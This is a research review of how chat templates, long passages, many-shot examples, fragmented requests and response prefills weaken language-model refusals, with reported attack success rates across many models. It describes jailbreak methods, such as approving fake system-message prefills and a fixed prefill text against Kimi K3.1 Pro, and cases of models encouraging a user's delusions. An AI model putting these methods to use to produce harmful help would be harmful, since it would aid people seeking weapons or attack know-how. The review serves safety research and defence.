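| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% | 86.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% |

Both judges show a rise in harmful answers on every model, but the size of the rise differs between them. Of the Vicuna answers that the word list counted as harmful, Llama Guard 2 counted fewer than half as harmful. One possible reason is that a chat model without its template behaves more like a base model. It may continue the request instead of answering it, which produces text with neither a refusal nor any help.

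Using another model's template usually weakened refusals less than using no template. With a template from OpenAI or Vicuna, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate stayed below 2% by either judge. Mistral-7B refused more often with these templates than with its own. Judged by the word list, the attack success rate was much higher for Vicuna with OpenAI's template, at 52.3%, and for GPT-3.5 with Vicuna's, at 86.2%, which was about the same as GPT-3.5's rate with no template. Lin and colleagues also swapped templates between models and found more harmful answers on most of them, again with Mistral as an exception. Safety training can evidently carry over to an unfamiliar format, but how well depends on the pair of model and template.

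In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B gave a harmful answer to only one of the same 520 requests, with or without its chat markers. Two differences in method probably explain why the rate without markers was much lower than in *ChatBug*. Lyu and colleagues put the request into a plain-text format instead of leaving it bare, and they counted an answer only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five scores for harm. On 400 requests they selected from categories where safety training tends to fail, the rate was 2.75% with the markers and 11.75% or 16.25% without them, depending on the plain-text format. Testing only on requests that a model almost always refuses can therefore miss a weakening of refusals that harder requests reveal.

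*ChatBug* also tested adversarial training as a remedy. The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna on examples of the attacks, which used altered templates and response prefills, and kept 40% of the examples for testing. After 20 passes through the data, the word-list rate for requests without a template had fallen from 90.6% to zero. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues regard this as a significant loss and compare it to the gap between a large and a small Llama-2 model. Training for only five passes lowered the score less, to 6.15, but Vicuna still gave harmful answers to 35.3% of requests in OpenAI's template. A safety reminder in the system message lowered the score to 6.07, almost as much as the full training, and left the rate without a template at 23.3%. The test examples contained the same kinds of change as the training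 examples, so the fall to zero does not show that the model would withstand a new kind.

### Removing the template one part at a time

If a missing chat template weakens refusals, some parts of it may matter more than others. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed the parts separately and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench. The template includes boundary markers, which show where the sequence or a turn begins or ends, and role markers, which identify the user and the assistant.

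| Model | Full template | No boundary markers | No role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

No single part of the chat template explains the results for all three models. Llama refused less as more of the template was removed, while Gemma changed little whichever parts were missing. Qwen's refusals weakened most when only the role markers were removed, even more than when the whole template was. In all three models, removing the role markers weakened refusals more than removing the boundary markers.

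*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides independent evidence that role markers matter. In Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, a simple linear rule could tell harmful content from harmless content using the internal values computed at the assistant label. If a model's refusals draw on that signal, removing the label removes the signal where it is clearest. But Gemma-2-2B kept most of its refusals without the role markers, even though Gemma models carry the signal, so its refusals must also depend on something else.

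Budathoki and colleagues published their study in September 2026, but the three models it used date from 2024. The experiments on spaces, padding and missing templates used models of the same age or older. The success rates therefore come from earlier models, mostly small open-weight ones, and do not show how often such changes would work on a model released in 2026.

The September study mainly examined knowledge distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate the token probabilities of a larger one. The researchers trained students on about 15,000 harmless instructions, formatted either with the chat template or as plain text, and tested them all with the normal template. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B had an attack success rate of 16.0% before distillation, 19.2% after training on plain text and 51.4% after training with the template.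 Training with the template also improved usefulness more, raising the student's score for similarity to reference answers from 22.4 to 30.2, compared with 23.6 for plain text. The researchers suggest that safety training links refusals to the template's markers, and that training on thousands of harmless answers after the same markers weakens this link.

A changed template can also make a model refuse more. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that combining a template written for safety with a system message about safety raised refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average. The models refused none of the harmless test prompts. Unlike a space or a missing marker, the system message gives the model an instruction, and the average does not show how much of the increase came from the template.

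## Can ordinary text placed before a request weaken refusals?

Spaces, unmasked padding and missing markers are faults in the format of a model's input. A stronger claim is that a long passage of good, coherent prose with no instruction, role or trigger can also move a model out of its safety-trained behaviour, just by coming before the request.

A 2026 forum post claims that ordinary text placed before a request can weaken refusals. The amateur who wrote it put dense essays in front of questions, got the impression that models then answered more boldly, and asked specialists to audit the measurements. The forum rejected the post automatically, so it illustrates how people make the claim but is not evidence for it. Its main example is that models criticised Western politics more harshly after reading an essay, from which the writer concludes that essays can bypass safety training in general.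 But a model's political tone could easily change while its refusals of dangerous requests stayed the same.

### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that a passage changes a model's tone or opinions. Any model that conditions on its input should behave this way, since this conditioning also lets it summarise a report or match the style of a letter. To measure the effect, a researcher has to ask the same question with and without the passage, enough times to distinguish a real change from normal variation between answers.

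A stronger claim is that ordinary text changes whether a model refuses borderline requests, which a sensible policy could either answer or refuse. The changed response may even be the right one, because the text can be a clue to who is asking, as when ten pages of a nursing textbook precede a question about dangerous drug doses. A good test would therefore use passages unrelated to the request.

The strongest version of the claim is that ordinary text can weaken refusals of clearly harmful requests. Testing it would require requests that the model reliably refuses at baseline, the same number of tries with and without the passage, and a judge that checks whether the answer gives real help. The passage would have to come before the request, and nothing else in the input could push the model towards complying. An incoherent control prefix of the same length would show whether coherence matters.

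A passage that weakens refusals of borderline requests would not necessarily weaken refusals of clearly harmful ones. Suppose the probability of a refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is how strongly the model tends to refuse, and a passage lowers z by 1. The refusal rate then falls from 50% to 27% for a borderline request, but only from 99% to about 97% for a clearly harmful one. Researchers have mostly tested opinions and clearly harmful requests rather than borderline ones, where a small effect would be easiest to see.

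### Reading changes stated opinions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested the weakest version of this effect. They asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 political questions, such as gun control, gave them political texts of up to 80,000 words to read, and then asked again. Half of the 14 topics in the texts leaned conservative and half progressive. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and gpt-oss-120b 6.7%. The answers tended to move towards the politics of the text.

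Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, but most probably aren't. When GPT-5 instead researched the topics on the web, which left only short excerpts and summaries in its input, it changed 1.7% of its answers.

One result fits the forum post's intuition that the whole passage matters, not just the facts in it. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading a selection of conservative texts, and the rate was still 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. But the books and the questions that followed were political, so the experiment does not show what neutral prose would do. The reading tests also contained no harmful requests.

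### Long padding in agent tasks

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in AI agents rather than in chat. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email program. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools and 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. They also ran harmless tasks to check whether the models could still do the work. To keep the tasks easy, they included step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first.

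They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, of four kinds:

- random tokens
- irrelevant text, taken from fiction in five genres
- relevant text, such as Wikipedia articles on the task's category
- descriptions of other tasks, with a note telling the model to ignore them.

Only the fiction and the relevant articles resemble the passages in the strong claim. The padding came either before or after the task. A model classified whether the agent had refused, and task completion was scored with a fixed rubric. The results below are for random tokens placed after the task.

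| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80%, to either 40% or 10% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Very high at every length, up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

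The two figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate come from the same paper. The rate falls to about 10% in the abstract and by half in the results section. On either figure, the model refused less at a length where it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the drop would have been of little use to an attacker. GPT-4.1-nano instead refused more, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of these extra refusals, which is plausible for a model that has just received 200,000 random tokens. At 800,000 tokens its refusal rate came back down, while its ability kept falling.

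Only the DeepSeek-V3.1 results hint that padding made an agent more dangerous. As padding increased up to 50,000 tokens, the model's score on harmful tasks rose slightly as its refusals dipped.

Some agents refused only after calling a tool, by which time they might have gathered information or sent something. These late refusals were a small share of all refusals, but in Grok 4 Fast the share grew with the length of the padding.

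None of these refusal rates was measured with a coherent passage before a request. For coherent text, Hadeliya and colleagues compare completion scores instead, again with the padding after the task. GPT-4.1-nano completed the largest share of the harmful tasks' steps when the padding was fiction, followed by relevant articles, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Fiction probably scored highest because it confused the model less, though it could instead have weakened the model's refusals. When the researchers moved random padding in front of the task, scores on harmful tasks declined more slowly in both models they compared, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. The models ran on hosted services, which may have added their own filters.

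### Ordinary passages around a harmful request

It is hard to separate a loss of safety from a loss of ability in *When Refusals Fail*. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported both whether a model refused and whether its answer was harmful. They combined each of 80 HarmBench requests with long, harmless, educational text that a small model had written on the same subject. A trained classifier acted as the judge.

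| Model | Baseline | With a long passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

The rise on Llama is far too large to be chance. The rise on Gemini is about five requests out of 80, which could be chance. These models also answered many of the requests without any passage.

In these tests, however, the request came before the passage. The researchers then tried the request at different positions in a prompt of about 20,000 tokens. On both Llama and Qwen, the attack success rate was much lower when the request was at the end than at the beginning, and Shah and colleagues recommend putting a user's request at the end for safety. Placing a passage before the request, as in the strong claim, was therefore the less effective attack. This counts against the suggestion that refusals fail when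 a harmful request follows pages of unrelated prose. In these models, a long gap between the request and the answer seems to have mattered more than the text before the request.

Passages on the request's subject weakened Llama's refusals much more than irrelevant filler made of web page code. This is evidence against the idea that any well-written text is enough to weaken them, although code is a poor substitute for an unrelated essay.

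Refusals and harmful answers sometimes fell together. Mistral refused less often when the passage was longer, but it also gave slightly fewer harmful answers. Qwen refused least often when the request was in the middle of the passage, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there, apparently because it overlooked the request.

A study of a different question, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), includes a control condition that is a better test of unrelated prose. The researchers took 100 requests from AdvBench and inserted each one, word for word, at a random point in the text of an ordinary book. A neutral question at the end asked the model to describe the procedure in the inserted text. The baseline was the same request and question without the book. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini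 3 Pro, the most recent set of models in research on ordinary passages and refusals.

The average attack success rate was 0% without the book, 4% with 16,000 tokens of its text, and 5% with 64,000. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and both Claude models, had a rate of zero at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash had a much higher rate than average, at 28% with 16,000 tokens and 45% with 64,000. Excluding Gemini 3 Flash, the average at 64,000 tokens was under 3%.

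The Gemini 3 Flash result is the best evidence for the strongest version of the claim. The requests were clearly harmful and unrelated to the prose, the model gave no fully harmful answers at baseline, and a rise of 45 requests in 100 is too large to be chance. However, the test does not quite match the claim, because the book text came both before and after each request, and the model had to follow an instruction to find the request. Results from the other 14 models show that a long passage does not generally have this effect.

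The low rates may slightly overstate how safe those models are. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so partial help counted as safe. A model could also appear safe because it missed the request. When the researchers inserted harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b recovered 95% of them without a book but only 75% at 64,000 tokens.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

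A conversation is another kind of text that comes before a request. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, looked inside three open-weight models for signs that the models were moving away from their usual character as a helpful assistant. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for answers the model gave as itself, and then for answers it gave while playing each of up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

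v = (mean for the default assistant) − (mean over all roles).

The position of a new answer along v indicates how close the model is to its default character.

They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing a user who was not attempting a jailbreak. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but all three drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

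Two results count against the strong claim, despite this apparent support. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the model's position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but very little of the change from its previous answer (R² of 0.10). So earlier text does not seem to keep moving the model by itself, and a plain practical request will tend to bring it back to its usual range. In one example, the researchers instructed Qwen to play a dealer in inside information, and it gave unethical advice. Several ordinary questions that called for explanations then returned it to that range and partly restored its refusals. It refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

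Lu and colleagues tested the link between drift and harmful answers in a different experiment. They assigned the model a role, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A role is an instruction, so we can't use this correlation to estimate how often a model would comply after an ordinary conversation about grief.

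The drifting conversations did produce a different kind of harm. In case studies with simulated users, Qwen encouraged one user's delusions, and Llama endorsed another's wish to leave the world behind. Neither user had asked for anything the model should have refused. These failures are serious and arose without a jailbreak, but they are selected examples, and the models had no reasoning training or had it switched off.

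### Long harmless reasoning before a request

Models that reason before they answer can produce a long passage themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of this reasoning affects refusals. In a pilot with 100 harmful requests, the open-weight model s1-32B complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The prompt was different in the last condition, so length may not be the only cause.

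Their main attack made models work through a long, harmless puzzle before reaching the harmful request. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests on four commercial models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and on 68% to 76% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the reasoning setting. These rates are not evidence that ordinary text weakens refusals, because each puzzle was an instruction that another model had fitted to the request and revised based on the target's responses.

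A separate measurement inside Qwen3-14B comes closer, because the researchers put an identical puzzle before every request and varied only how much of the reasoning they kept. They first found a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and is closely tied to refusing. The strength of the refusal signal is

R = ⟨h_last, v_refusal⟩,

where h_last is the activation at the last token of the input and v_refusal is that direction, scaled to length one. As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, R fell for harmful requests and hardly changed for harmless ones. This suggests that a long stretch of harmless text between the puzzle and the answer can weaken the signal behind a refusal, at least in a model that has been busy with something else. A weaker signal need not mean a failed refusal, and the text was the model's own work on a task,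 which is rather different from an essay that somebody pasted in.

### When the surrounding text carries harmful content

Many-shot prompting also puts a long text before a request, but the text is a series of examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. These examples are adversarial even though they contain no command, so their success does not show whether harmless prose weakens refusals.

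Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reported that even harmless text placed before a request can weaken refusals. They placed up to 128,000 tokens of harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, essays, or placeholder Latin before one of 50 requests that models had refused when asked alone. On Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones. Essays weakened them even more on the Llama-3.1 models and on Qwen-2.5-72B. The researchers concluded that length matters more than content.

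All of these comparisons also included an opening instruction that told the model its safety rules were off, which weakens their support for the claim. In an earlier test with harmful examples and a plain instruction to be helpful, the models mostly resisted, with some weakening near the maximum length. The comparisons show that a long, harmless text can help a jailbreak instruction work, but not what the essays would have done alone. The jailbreak instruction may also explain why placeholder Latin worked here when irrelevant filler did so little in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*.

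A harmful request can also be split across a long, innocent-looking text, which was the main subject of the study by Fu and colleagues. They broke each request into two to four fragments, none of which stated it in full, and scattered them through a book. The same neutral question at the end led the model to put the fragments together. The average attack success rate was 58% with 64,000 tokens of book text, compared with 5% when the request appeared in the text word for word.

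The book itself contributed little of that, since the rate was already 45% with the fragments and no book. The models the researchers checked could usually reconstruct harmless requests from fragments of the same kind, so confusion alone doesn't explain why models failed to refuse a harmful aim that they had to infer.

More reasoning made the fragments less effective. At 64,000 tokens, the attack success rate against gpt-oss-120b was 88% at the model's lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that longer reasoning went with weaker refusals, but most of that reasoning was about a puzzle. With the fragments, the reasoning was about the request itself, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b identified the request as harmful more often when it reasoned for longer.

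## What happens when someone else writes the start of the model's answer?

Unlike a long passage placed before a request, a response prefill fixes how the model's answer begins. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues reported that prefills drew harmful answers from every open-weight model they tested, including models that refused most harmful requests when asked directly. The evidence that prefixes weaken safety training in recent models is strongest for prefills. Prefills are also the kind of prefix most often written to defeat a refusal.

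### From formatting tool to jailbreak

Developers ordinarily use prefill to control the format of an answer. For example, if a developer supplies an opening brace as the first character, the model continues with a record in JSON, a standard data format, instead of a friendly sentence that a program cannot read. Anthropic gave this example in its older guide to the feature, where it also recommended prefill for skipping introductions and for keeping a model in character during long role-play.

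The model draws its own first token from P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k), where x is the complete input and ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k are the *k* fixed tokens. In the JSON example, *k* is 1.

A prefill can have a large effect even on a model that almost never gives a harmful answer by itself. The chance that a model will write a particular opening and then give harmful help is

P(opening | x) × P(harmful help | x, opening).

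Safety training can make a model very unlikely to open its answer agreeably while leaving it likely to give harmful help after such an opening. For example, a model might write a certain agreeable opening once in 10,000 answers and follow it with harmful help nine times in ten. Asked directly, it would produce such an answer about once in 11,000 tries, but if someone else wrote the opening, it would do so nine times in ten. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow alignment.

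Dotsinski and Eustratiadis call the attack sockpuppetting. A sock puppet is a false identity that lets one person speak as another, and here the attacker speaks as the model. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also combined prefills with an optimised search, but they used one type of opening on three models that Struppek and colleagues describe as small or outdated.

### Is a prefill a non-instructional prefix?

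Some prefills are non-instructional. An opening brace, for example, contains no instruction, assigns no role and did not come from optimisation. The same is true of an opening that begins a list of steps on the requested subject, although whoever wrote it almost certainly wanted to prevent a refusal. Other prefills contain an instruction or a role, even though they appear in the answer instead of the prompt. Some of these imitate a system message that tells the model to help, and others present the model as an expert.

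A harmful prefill pushes the answer toward its own content, whereas an ordinary essay would have to weaken refusals even though its content is unrelated to the request. The success of harmful prefills is therefore not evidence that neutral text weakens refusals. The closest thing to a test of neutral openings is still Lin and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in which starting the answer with a single digit or letter raised the rate of harmful answers.

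### A test on 50 open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 50 models from six providers, including versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and 4, gpt-oss, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. Their main test used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unmistakably harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A version of Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed wrote the openings for 20 of the 23 types, each in five variants. Short programs made the other three types by distorting existing openings. Preparing the attack therefore required little skill and no search.

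Two models judged the answers. gpt-oss-safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help someone do harm, and the researchers counted a score of at least 4 as harmful. Qwen3Guard labelled each answer as harmful or not. The main results use the lower of the two scores, so an answer counted as harmful only if both judges rated it that way. The researchers did not show the judges the prefill, so its wording could not make an answer count as harmful.

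Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant *v* of type *a* succeeded on request *r*, and 0 otherwise. With R as the set of requests, the two success rates are

ASR_best = max_a (1/|R|) Σ_r max_v S(r, a, v)

ASR_any = (1/|R|) Σ_r max_(a,v) S(r, a, v).

The best-type rate measures how often an attacker succeeds using one type of opening for all requests, trying its five variants on each. The any-type rate measures how often at least one of all 115 openings works on a request.

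To give the best-type baseline the same benefit from selection as the prefills, the researchers divided the 115 answers to each request without a prefill into 23 groups of five and used the best group. The number of tries mattered, because over all 115 tries without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

Prefills raised the rates well above these baselines. The most effective single type succeeded on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7, and on more than 90% with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The rate was lower for the reasoning version, at about 32%. With all 115 openings available, that version's rate was 75%, and the rate for nearly all the other models was close to 100%.

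These rates measure whether a model gives help that looks useful. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so the rates are an imperfect measure of danger. Most of the requests were also general questions, and a prefilled model might do worse on a specialist's technical problem.

### The wording of the opening

The average success rates on six large models differed greatly between types of opening.

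| Type of opening | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a system message that approves the request | 73.7% |
| Invented scholarly citation on the subject | 67.5% |
| Start of step-by-step instructions on the subject | 67.3% |
| Agreement that names the subject | 47.1% |
| General agreement | 19.6% |

The most successful type of prefill contains an instruction, but the third did almost as well without one, so a prefill can defeat refusals even if it doesn't tell the model to do anything. Prefills that merely agreed to help were much less effective, even with five tries per request. Prefills that claimed an innocent purpose and prefills with the words spelled backwards were among the three least successful types.

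None of the 23 types of opening was neutral. One began with irrelevant, encyclopedia-like sentences but ended by agreeing to the request. The study therefore can't show how much of the effect would come from forcing any opening at all, though the differences between types show that the content accounts for a good part of it.

Results on base models, which have not had the fine-tuning that produces a chat model, suggest that prefills do more than prevent refusals. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the best type of opening raised the success rate from 33.5% to 89.4%. An opening establishes what kind of text should follow, so the model is more likely to write a usable answer instead of drifting off topic. The same effect may explain some of the rise on chat models. It cannot explain all of it, because when a model reliably refuses, the prefill must first overcome the refusal.

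### Why size gave no clear protection

Within each model family, the any-type rate was usually similar for small and large models, but among the Qwen3-2507 reasoning models it was higher for the larger ones. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training matters more than the number of parameters.

However, an attacker with 115 openings succeeds so often that the any-type rate can show only small differences, so the best-type rate is more informative. The table gives both rates for five of the original Qwen3 models, with the opening placed at the start of the reasoning.

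| Model | Any type: baseline | Any type: prefill | Best type: baseline | Best type: prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.9% | 91.6% | 55.3% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8% | 92.2% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.2% | 96.1% | 16.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.5% | 89.9% | 11.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 97.8% | 27.9% | 81.6% |

With a prefill, the best-type rate fell steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, though the any-type rate doesn't show this. The best-type rate then jumped back to 81.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which was also easier to break without a prefill. Size may have helped a little within part of this family, but it didn't reliably protect the models. When the researchers put the prefill after the reasoning instead, even the partial trend disappeared, with a best-type rate of 77.1% for the smallest model and 88.8% for the one with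 8 billion parameters.

The scoring rule also made a large difference for the 8-billion-parameter model when the opening was in the reasoning. Its best-type rate was 91.1% according to gpt-oss-safeguard and 98.3% according to Qwen3Guard, but 68.7% when both judges had to agree on the same answer. With the opening after the reasoning, the corresponding rates were 89.4%, 100% and 88.8%. The judges probably disagreed about answers that contained harmful reasoning followed by a refusal.

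### Models that reason before they answer

When Struppek and colleagues wrote the opening of the reasoning for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, successful attacks usually produced the harmful material in the reasoning, and the model often still refused in its final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning they inspected was well organised, often as a list of steps or working code. This is the right choice for open-weight models, whose users can read everything the model writes. On a service that hides the reasoning, the same output might do much less harm.

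Placing the opening after an empty reasoning stage also worked well on several models, though the answers tended to be less detailed. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next mostly reasoned anyway, despite the marker that was supposed to end their reasoning.

gpt-oss-120b was the clearest case of reasoning that protected a model. With the opening in its reasoning channel, the any-type rate was only 25%. The model typically explained in a few words why it could not help, and then refused. But when the researchers left that channel empty and placed the opening in the final answer, the any-type rate rose to at least 99%. The protection depended on a step that anyone running the model could skip.

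Openings written for a specific model could get around its reasoning without skipping it. The researchers studied gpt-oss's responses to borderline requests outside the test set and found that they usually began with a short safety check. They then wrote an opening in the style of such a check, concluding that the request was allowed. It succeeded on 92.2% of the test requests, and the harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general-purpose openings. A similar approach raised the success rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next from about 32% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the researchers also cut its reasoning short. A low success rate with general-purpose openings is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from someone who has studied it.

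### The cost in mathematics and science

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model less capable. To measure this effect, Struppek and colleagues added prefills to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

gpt-oss-120b lost a great deal when its reasoning channel was empty. Without a prefill it solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. Almost every type of opening lowered that score, by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The imitation system message, the most successful type in the attacks, cost 17.4 points, and the invented citation cost 37.7. On the science questions the average loss was 14.8 points, from a baseline of 70.3%.

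Most of the loss in ability seems to come from the missing reasoning rather than from the opening itself. The prefill written for gpt-oss let the model go on reasoning, and it lowered scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. Both versions of Qwen3-Next also went on working through the problems, and they kept nearly all their mathematical ability with most openings. The exceptions were mainly openings that broke up the text, and these rarely worked as attacks.

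An attacker may not need the reasoning ability that the model loses. Many harmful requests ask for facts, which a model can recall without much reasoning. Requests for original scientific work would need that ability, but the study did not test any.

Someone who has the model's parameters can also remove refusals by editing them, though this takes more work than prefilling. Struppek and colleagues compared prefills with published "abliterated" models, which other people had edited in this way. With five tries per request and no prefill, the edited models gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests for gpt-oss-120b, and to 91.6% and 78.2% for the two versions of Qwen3-Next. GPT-5.2 then compared pairs of harmful answers for clarity and detail. It chose the prefilled model's answer in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss, but mostly chose the edited models' answers for Qwen3-Next.

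### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The weakness has persisted in newer models. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Seventeen days later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly. With a prefill, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and did so in every area they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

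They used the same short text for every request. In one respect, this is a stronger result than the any-type rates from February, because an attacker doesn't need 115 openings or a second model to write them. It also qualifies the earlier finding that openings work better when they name the subject. A fixed text can't name the subject of each new request, but at its best this one succeeded 99.4% of the time. That rate is a maximum, so it doesn't show the average effect of a prefill on this model, but extra tries or ordinary variation between answers could not plausibly raise 0.3% to anything close to it.

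*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI took a different precaution against misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Unlike safety training, which limits what a model agrees to do, this limits what it can do, so a prefill should not be able to restore the missing knowledge. But the removal had a modest effect and left most of the ability for a prefill to elicit. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

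Few people can run the model at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. A company or a well-funded group could rent the hardware.

### Which commercial services accept a prefill

While DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Huawei Cloud document prefill as a feature of their services, Anthropic is withdrawing it from Claude.

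Before the withdrawal, prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which a Claude model reasons before it answers. Customers therefore could not write the start of the model's reasoning, which Struppek and colleagues later did with open-weight models. Anthropic also rejected any prefill that ended in a space, according to its older guide.

Anthropic began removing prefill in 2026. Its *Release notes* list Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February, as a model that does not support it. According to its *Prompting best practices*, the change applies to all models from the Claude 4.6 generation on and to Claude Mythos Preview. If a customer sends one of these models a partly written answer to continue, the service returns an error.

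Anthropic's older models still accept prefills, so the feature is disappearing as the company replaces them. One of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, is still among its current models. Its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, came out on 7 October, and Anthropic warns in the notes for that model that code with a prefill can now fail. Anthropic has also scheduled the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also predates the change, for 30 November.

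Anthropic's stated reason is that its newer models follow instructions well enough that developers no longer need prefill for most purposes. Developers who want JSON can use structured outputs, a feature that makes the answer follow a set format, and those who want no introduction can ask the model to leave it out. Anthropic also says customers used prefills to get past unnecessary refusals, and it now recommends a clear prompt instead. Prefills could thus help customers whose harmless requests the model had wrongly declined, as well as attackers.

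Customers can still insert messages in the assistant's name earlier in a conversation. Such a message is complete before the new answer starts, so the model generates the first token of that answer itself. For an answer that broke off, Anthropic suggests quoting its last words in the user's message and asking the model to continue, which turns the prefill into an instruction that the model can decline.

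Closing the interface stops customers from using the attack, whatever Anthropic's reason. It does not show how the newer Claude models would respond to a harmful opening, and outside researchers can no longer test this through the ordinary API.

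## Why do these prefixes work?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. They overlap, but each places the failure at a different point and predicts a different experimental result.

| Explanation | What the prefix does | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | Takes the answer past the few tokens that safety training changed | Chat and base models differ mainly at the start of an answer |
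| A weaker refusal signal | Changes the activations that lead to a refusal | The signal drops when a refusal fails, and restoring it brings refusals back |
| Plain continuation | Supplies text for the model to carry on | A base model without safety training depends on the opening in the same way |

### Safety training changes the first few tokens most

If alignment is shallow, a chat model behaves much like its base model except in how it begins an answer to a harmful request. Qi and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 wrote a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions in their benchmark. The researchers then gave the chat model and its base model the same answer, token by token, and measured how far apart the two models' predictions were at each place *k*:

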